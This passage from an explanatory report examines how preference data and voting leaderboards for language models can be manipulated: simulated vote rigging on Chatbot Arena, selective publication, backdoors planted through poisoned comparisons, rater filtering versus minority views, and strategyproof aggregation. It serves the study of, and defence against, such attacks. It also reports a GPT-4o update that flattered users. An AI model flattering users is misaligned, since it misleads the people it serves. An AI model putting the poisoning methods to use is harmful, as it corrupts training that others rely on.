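Visitors aren't told which models they are comparing until they have voted, but several teams found that an attacker could often work it out. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated such an attack using past votes. About 700 dishonest votes were enough to move the second-ranked model to first place. Casting them took about 45,000 conversations, because the attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the pair. Moving the fourth-ranked model to first took about 1,900 votes and 120,000 conversations.

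Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that rigging votes on other models as well as the target was more efficient than rigging votes on the target alone, because the Bradley–Terry fit links all the scores. Adding hundreds of votes to a record of 1.7 million could improve a model's rank. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a smaller public dataset of just over 100,000 votes and 55 models. Slanted votes, favourable prompts and extra copies of other models could each raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and together by up to 45. The largest gains from slanted votes required up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the dataset, but a gain of two or three places often required less than 2% of the dataset.

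Rankings can also change without much manipulation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that researchers changed which model ranked first by removing 0.003% of the votes. This is possible when the leading models have almost equal scores. A reward model trained on the same votes might hardly change if those few were missing, so a fragile ranking does not prove that the votes are equally dangerous when used for training.

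All the attacks in these three papers were simulated. In January 2025, Arena's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. They already limited how fast people could vote and tried to detect bots and malicious users, and they were adding logins and more bot checks. Fleisig and colleagues showed in 2026 that the underlying voting method was still easy to manipulate, but they tested it on past data, not against the live site's defences.

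### Choosing which results to publish

Even when votes are honest, a company can also gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million Arena comparisons and identified 27 versions that Meta had tested privately before releasing Llama 4. They argue that this practice inflates scores and favours a few large companies.

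Some of the inflation comes from luck. If 27 versions were equally good and each measured score had a typical error of five points, the highest score would be about ten points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a similar inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that the error disappears as new votes arrive. LMArena says that any company may test several versions and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes.

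New votes correct for luck, but a version that won because it uses more headings and bold text will keep winning. Choosing the best of 27 versions is a form of best-of-n selection in which people's votes replace the reward model's score, and it can over-optimize for whatever voters like.

Companies also receive data from Arena that they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers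 worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models, and LMArena was defending its product.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

In March 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay and withdrew it within a day, after hostile users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Tay did not use RLHF, so we can learn little from it about poisoned comparisons.

None of the 2025 and 2026 cases described here is a confirmed poisoning of a commercial model's preference data. GPT-4o's users did not need to coordinate, OpenAI itself designed the reward behind the goblins, and the attacks on Arena were simulated and meant to change a ranking, not to train a model.

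A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an attack becomes publicly known only if someone discovers it and then discloses it. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of discovering a successful attack and a 20% chance of announcing one it has discovered. There would then be about a 35% chance that none of ten successful attacks became public. The chance of discovering a backdoor may be lower than 50%, because tests on ordinary prompts would miss it.

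Failures that are easy to see are therefore more likely to enter the public record. Millions of people could notice that ChatGPT was flattering them, and OpenAI withdrew the update in less than a week. Anyone could also see the goblins, but finding their cause took months. If a model recommended one company's products slightly too often, or wrote insecure code for a particular library, each user might see only one odd answer and have no reason to report it.

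In its statements about GPT-4o, OpenAI says it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in training and to evaluate new versions. It doesn't say how many votes it used, how much weight they had, or whether it screened them for bots and coordinated accounts. Arena has published more about its defences against dishonest voting, although it started as a way to compare models, not to train them.

Outsiders also have to rely on the company's own account of a failure. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing rewards across its training datasets, and nobody without access to those datasets could repeat the analysis. An independent test of its account of GPT-4o would likewise require the votes, the other reward signals and the weight OpenAI gave each.

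## Whether cost, diversity and robustness trade off against each other

Fixing one of RLHF's problems can make another worse. Hiring raters from more countries raises costs, and deleting unusual labels to stop attackers may also delete a minority's views. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that such conflicts are unavoidable.

### The alignment trilemma

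Their workshop position paper proposes an "alignment trilemma": no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at once. It defines the three terms as follows:

- **Representative:** the reward model's estimate of a policy's value is within ε of the average value that people in the population place on it.
- **Tractable:** the data and computing needed grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε.
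- **Robust:** after a random disturbance, such as poisoned data or a change in users' requests, the policy's average value stays above a chosen minimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

The paper claims that being both representative and robust takes at least on the order of

κ × 2^d / (ε² × n × δ)

operations, where d is the number of dimensions of context and n is the size of the population. Each extra dimension doubles the cost.

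Sahoo and colleagues do not derive this bound or define κ, and they call their analysis "complexity sketches". The formula divides by n, so the bound falls as the population grows, although they argue that it should rise. Their estimates of the total run from 10^16 to 10^51 operations. If an operation is one arithmetic step, OpenAI used about half a million times the lower estimate for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning in 2022.

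The paper describes what happens when a laboratory secures any two of the properties. Choosing like-minded raters produces cheap, consistent labels but a narrow range of values. Recruiting widely lets in poisoned labels, and planning for every person and every attack takes too much computing. These trade-offs are plausible, but the paper doesn't prove that no method can avoid them.

The definitions also accept models that the argument needs to exclude. A policy that everyone dislikes counts as representative if the reward model correctly predicts the dislike. A model that gives every user the same polite refusal ignores its training labels, so poisoned labels can't affect it. If the chosen minimum is low enough for that refusal to pass, the model can meet all three conditions with little compute. Because the disturbances are random, a model with a backdoor that only one disturbance in a million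 triggers would still count as robust with δ at 0.001, even though a real attacker would choose that disturbance.

### What a random sample can estimate

Estimating an average doesn't get harder as the population grows. Suppose each person values a fixed policy somewhere between 0 and 1, and a laboratory asks n people chosen at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that their average misses the population's by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure chance q gives

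n = ln(2/q) / (2ε²).

The laboratory needs about 18,400 people for an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Sahoo and colleagues say that global representation requires 10 million to 100 million samples.

The calculation covers only one policy and one average, but Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model must also generalize to new responses, to new prompts, and to people who were not sampled. Hoeffding's inequality deals only with generalizing to unsampled people. If people's views in one context revealed nothing about their views in any other, 2^50 contexts would require about 2 × 10^19 ratings. The number of ratings needed could therefore grow exponentially, but only if judgements in one context predict very little about judgements in others.

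The raters also have to be a random sample. Suppose the laboratory can't reach one group, making up 10% of the population, that values the policy at 0.2 while everyone else values it at 0.8. The true average is 0.74, but the estimate will settle at 0.80 however many people the laboratory asks.

An average can also hide a policy's failure to benefit a minority. A policy with a value of 1 for 95% of people and 0 for the rest has the same average as one with a value of 0.95 for everyone. A laboratory would need to sample about 1.8 million people at random to estimate the average within a group that makes up 1% of the population as accurately as the overall average.

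The paper underestimates how many comparisons developers collect and overestimates how many annotators they use. Its figure of 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons fits the Atari experiments of 2017, but the published language-model projects collected between tens of thousands and 1.4 million. It puts the usual pool at about 1,000 annotators, whereas InstructGPT had about 40. The complaint that RLHF relies on a narrow group of raters is therefore stronger than these figures suggest, but the evidence for it doesn't come from the trilemma. Sahoo and colleagues write that current systems have "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits".

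### A minority or an attack

The case that diversity conflicts with security is stronger. Suppose 1,000 raters judge the same 100 pairs of responses, and 50 of them disagree with everyone else on the same 20 pairs. Carelessness can't explain this, because careless raters would make their mistakes on different pairs. The 50 could be members of a religious minority or accounts controlled by one attacker.

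Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters disagree with the rest. They could be a sincere minority or attackers, and if their labels would be identical in both cases, a filter that uses only labels can't tell which they are. If it keeps their labels, an attacker may control 5% of the data, about the share at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor reached the finished model. If it deletes them, it may remove a sincere minority's view from the reward model's training data. If nine out of ten such groups were sincere, deleting them all would exclude nine minorities for every attack it stopped. More data wouldn't help, since 5,000 dissenters among 100,000 raters would pose the same problem.

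Filtering is difficult even when raters are lazy rather than hostile. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filtering methods on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people rated the safety of AI conversations, and 19 of them were spammers. The other was an opinion survey of 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers.

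On the survey, no method classified raters more accurately than treating everyone as honest. On the safety ratings, two methods did slightly better, but only when they removed few raters. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved further from those of the honest raters.

The methods tended to assume that spammers answer at random, but most of the real spammers looked like honest raters, and the recognizable ones gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with other raters more often than a sincere dissenter does. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using test questions with known answers and information such as the time spent on a task. These checks would catch many lazy raters, but an attacker could take the time to answer the test questions correctly.

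Another approach is to check each rater's consistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* had 100 people rate how harmful various prompts were, and measured how often each person rated similar prompts differently. Demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of this inconsistency, so removing inconsistent raters should not single out a particular group. However, consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, and removing the others changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This check would also miss an attacker who rated similar prompts consistently.

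Protecting minority views from spam costs money too. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a way to separate spam from disagreement between groups. In simulations, its estimates of a minority's opinion became less accurate as spam increased, and smaller groups needed more labels per item. This is partly because small samples often miss small groups. If a group makes up 10% of raters, three randomly chosen raters will include none of its members 73% of the time, and fifteen will include none 21% of the time.

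### Raters who gain by misreporting

Otherwise honest people can also distort the data if they know how a laboratory will use it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats data collection as a problem of designing incentives, because raters can gain by misreporting their preferences when training follows the Borda count.

In the earlier example, 51% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A, so B has the highest average win rate, 0.745. If the 51% falsely report their ranking as A, C, B, then B loses to C, its average win rate falls to 0.49, and the majority's true first choice, A, wins with 0.51.

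A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In one of their examples, response A is worth 0.5 to each of two raters, while response B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. A has the higher total, 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends that A is worth nothing to them, B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. They also prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

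Ensuring that raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences can greatly lower the average value of the chosen response. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k raters can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average value. The proof uses a voting theorem under which such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed responses. Suppose ten raters each have a favourite response worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to all ten. Following one rater produces an average of 0.1 instead of 0.99.

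Their proposed rule avoids this limit by adding assumptions. It fits a separate reward function to each rater, as a weighted sum of features such as warmth and length, and takes the median weight for each feature across raters. Because the weights are uncertain, it picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that fit the data.

Say five raters give warmth weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. If the last rater claims a weight of 100 instead, the average jumps from 0.46 to 20.28, but the median stays at 0.4. That rater can move the median only by claiming a weight below 0.4, which lowers it, further from the 0.9 they want.

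The guarantee holds only if training can adjust each feature independently, for example by making replies warmer without making them longer. The rule is also only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can let raters gain something by lying. The possible gain falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons per rater.

Part of the limit on the rule's error grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is now the number of comparisons per rater. If the number of raters doubles, keeping that part constant takes four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. Diversity therefore trades off against cost, though the limit may be loose.

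The median can also fail a minority with strong preferences. In the college-advice example, suppose 80% of users give mentions of the Pell Grant a weight of −0.1 and the other 20% give them a weight of 1. The average is 0.12, which favours mentioning the grant, but the median is −0.1, which counts against it. As raters are added, the median rule approaches the best average result only if the median settles close to the average, which it won't do here.

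*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes two strategyproof rules that also respect unanimous preferences, again assuming that values are weighted sums of features. One holds a separate vote on each question. The other, called random dictatorship, picks a rater at random and does what that person prefers. A single model can at least approximately reproduce the average effects of random dictatorship. Both rules ignore how strongly people say they feel, since otherwise raters could gain by exaggerating. This discards information that would have helped the students who need the grant.

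### An experiment that measured the trade-off

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both representation and resistance to misreporting. Their rule gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest win rate against any rival. People who rank a response first choose it over every rival, so its lowest win rate is at least their share of the population.

In the example with A, B and C, the lowest win rates are 51%, 49% and 0%, which match the shares of first choices exactly. The lie that worked under the Borda count now backfires:

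| Rule | Everyone is honest | The 51% pretend to rank A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Always B | Always A |
| Lowest win rates | A 51%, B 49% | A 34%, B 33%, C 33% |

The researchers tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured popularity as the chance of beating a randomly chosen film, and representation as the smallest ratio of a film's probability to the share of people who ranked it first. RLHF scored 0.78 for popularity and 0 for representation, while the new rule scored 0.60 and 0.49. Adjusting a setting that favours widely liked films could raise the new rule's popularity to RLHF's level, but its representation then fell to 0.

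A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite film's probability by 0.061 on average under RLHF and 0.012 under Nash learning. With the new rule at an intermediate setting, the gain was less than 0.001. Representation and resistance to manipulation therefore improved together, while popularity fell. This is evidence against a general conflict between diversity and robustness, though it comes from one small set of films.

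Kim and colleagues also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, but did not test manipulation on it. On simulated preferences for colours, the rule produced better representation than DPO but a much lower win rate. On more realistic prompts the differences were small, partly because another model had to classify the responses. Training took about as much computation as ordinary RLHF and more than DPO.

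Proportional rules also give attackers their share, which is risky when a user can repeat a dangerous request until the model answers it.

### Opening feedback to the public

Inviting anyone to give feedback brings in more kinds of people but also more attackers. To control 5% of the labels in a team of 40 equally productive contractors, an attacker needs two people the laboratory has hired. Among 100,000 honest volunteers, the attacker needs about 5,300 accounts, but these may be easy to create. If each costs 10 cents, the accounts cost $530.

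Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated an open system of this kind in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. Community Notes lets users of the social network X add context to posts, and publishes a note if people with different views rate it helpful. Its algorithm also removes raters who keep disagreeing with the final decisions.

The simulation had 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. The filter worked well while fewer than about 10% of raters were voting down helpful notes. At about 12%, every published note was unhelpful. The bad raters had shifted the consensus that the filter used to judge them, without coordinating. Nobody trained a language model in this experiment, so 12% is not a threshold for RLHF. But any filter that judges raters by agreement with the group could fail in the same way.

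### Changes that help on two fronts

Choosing raters at random, instead of accepting volunteers, should improve both representation and security. Suppose 50 people in a population of one million plan to corrupt the labels. If anyone can sign up, all 50 can join. If the laboratory invites people at random and 5% accept, it has to send 20,000 invitations to recruit 1,000 raters, and those invitations would reach only one of the 50 on average. The low acceptance rate could still bias the sample, because people who accept may differ from those who refuse.

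Stratified sampling, which recruits a set number of people from each group, can also make small groups much cheaper to study. For the group that makes up 1% of the population, a laboratory could recruit 18,400 members directly instead of sampling 1.8 million people. Recruiting more members makes it harder for impostors to become a majority of the group's sample. An ordinary sample of 18,400 people would contain about 184 members of the group, so an attacker would need to fill only 93 of those places for a majority. With 18,400 places for the group, the attacker would need to fill more than 9,000.

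A theorem about classifiers, a different kind of model that sorts cases into categories, supports the link between representation and security. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) proved that an attacker who corrupts part of the data can sometimes force any learning method to produce an unfair classifier, however large the dataset, and that the unfairness can be worse when the protected group is underrepresented. An attacker who controls 1% of the data has half as many examples as a group that makes up 2% of it, but only a twentieth as many as a group that makes up 20%.

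*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) covers systems in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It reports that standard defences against poisoning may exclude honest participants whose data are unusual, especially members of minorities. Recruiting more of those people would make their data less unusual, so the defences would be less likely to flag them as attackers.

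Verifying identity would make false accounts more expensive. If each one cost $20 instead of 10 cents, the attack on 100,000 volunteers would cost over $100,000. Verification would also help with the 50 dissenters, because it could show whether they were 50 people or one. But some people lack identity documents, and others won't give honest opinions about religion or politics under their real names, so strict checks could make the sample less representative. The checks also wouldn't expose 50 real people whom an attacker had paid to give the same answers.
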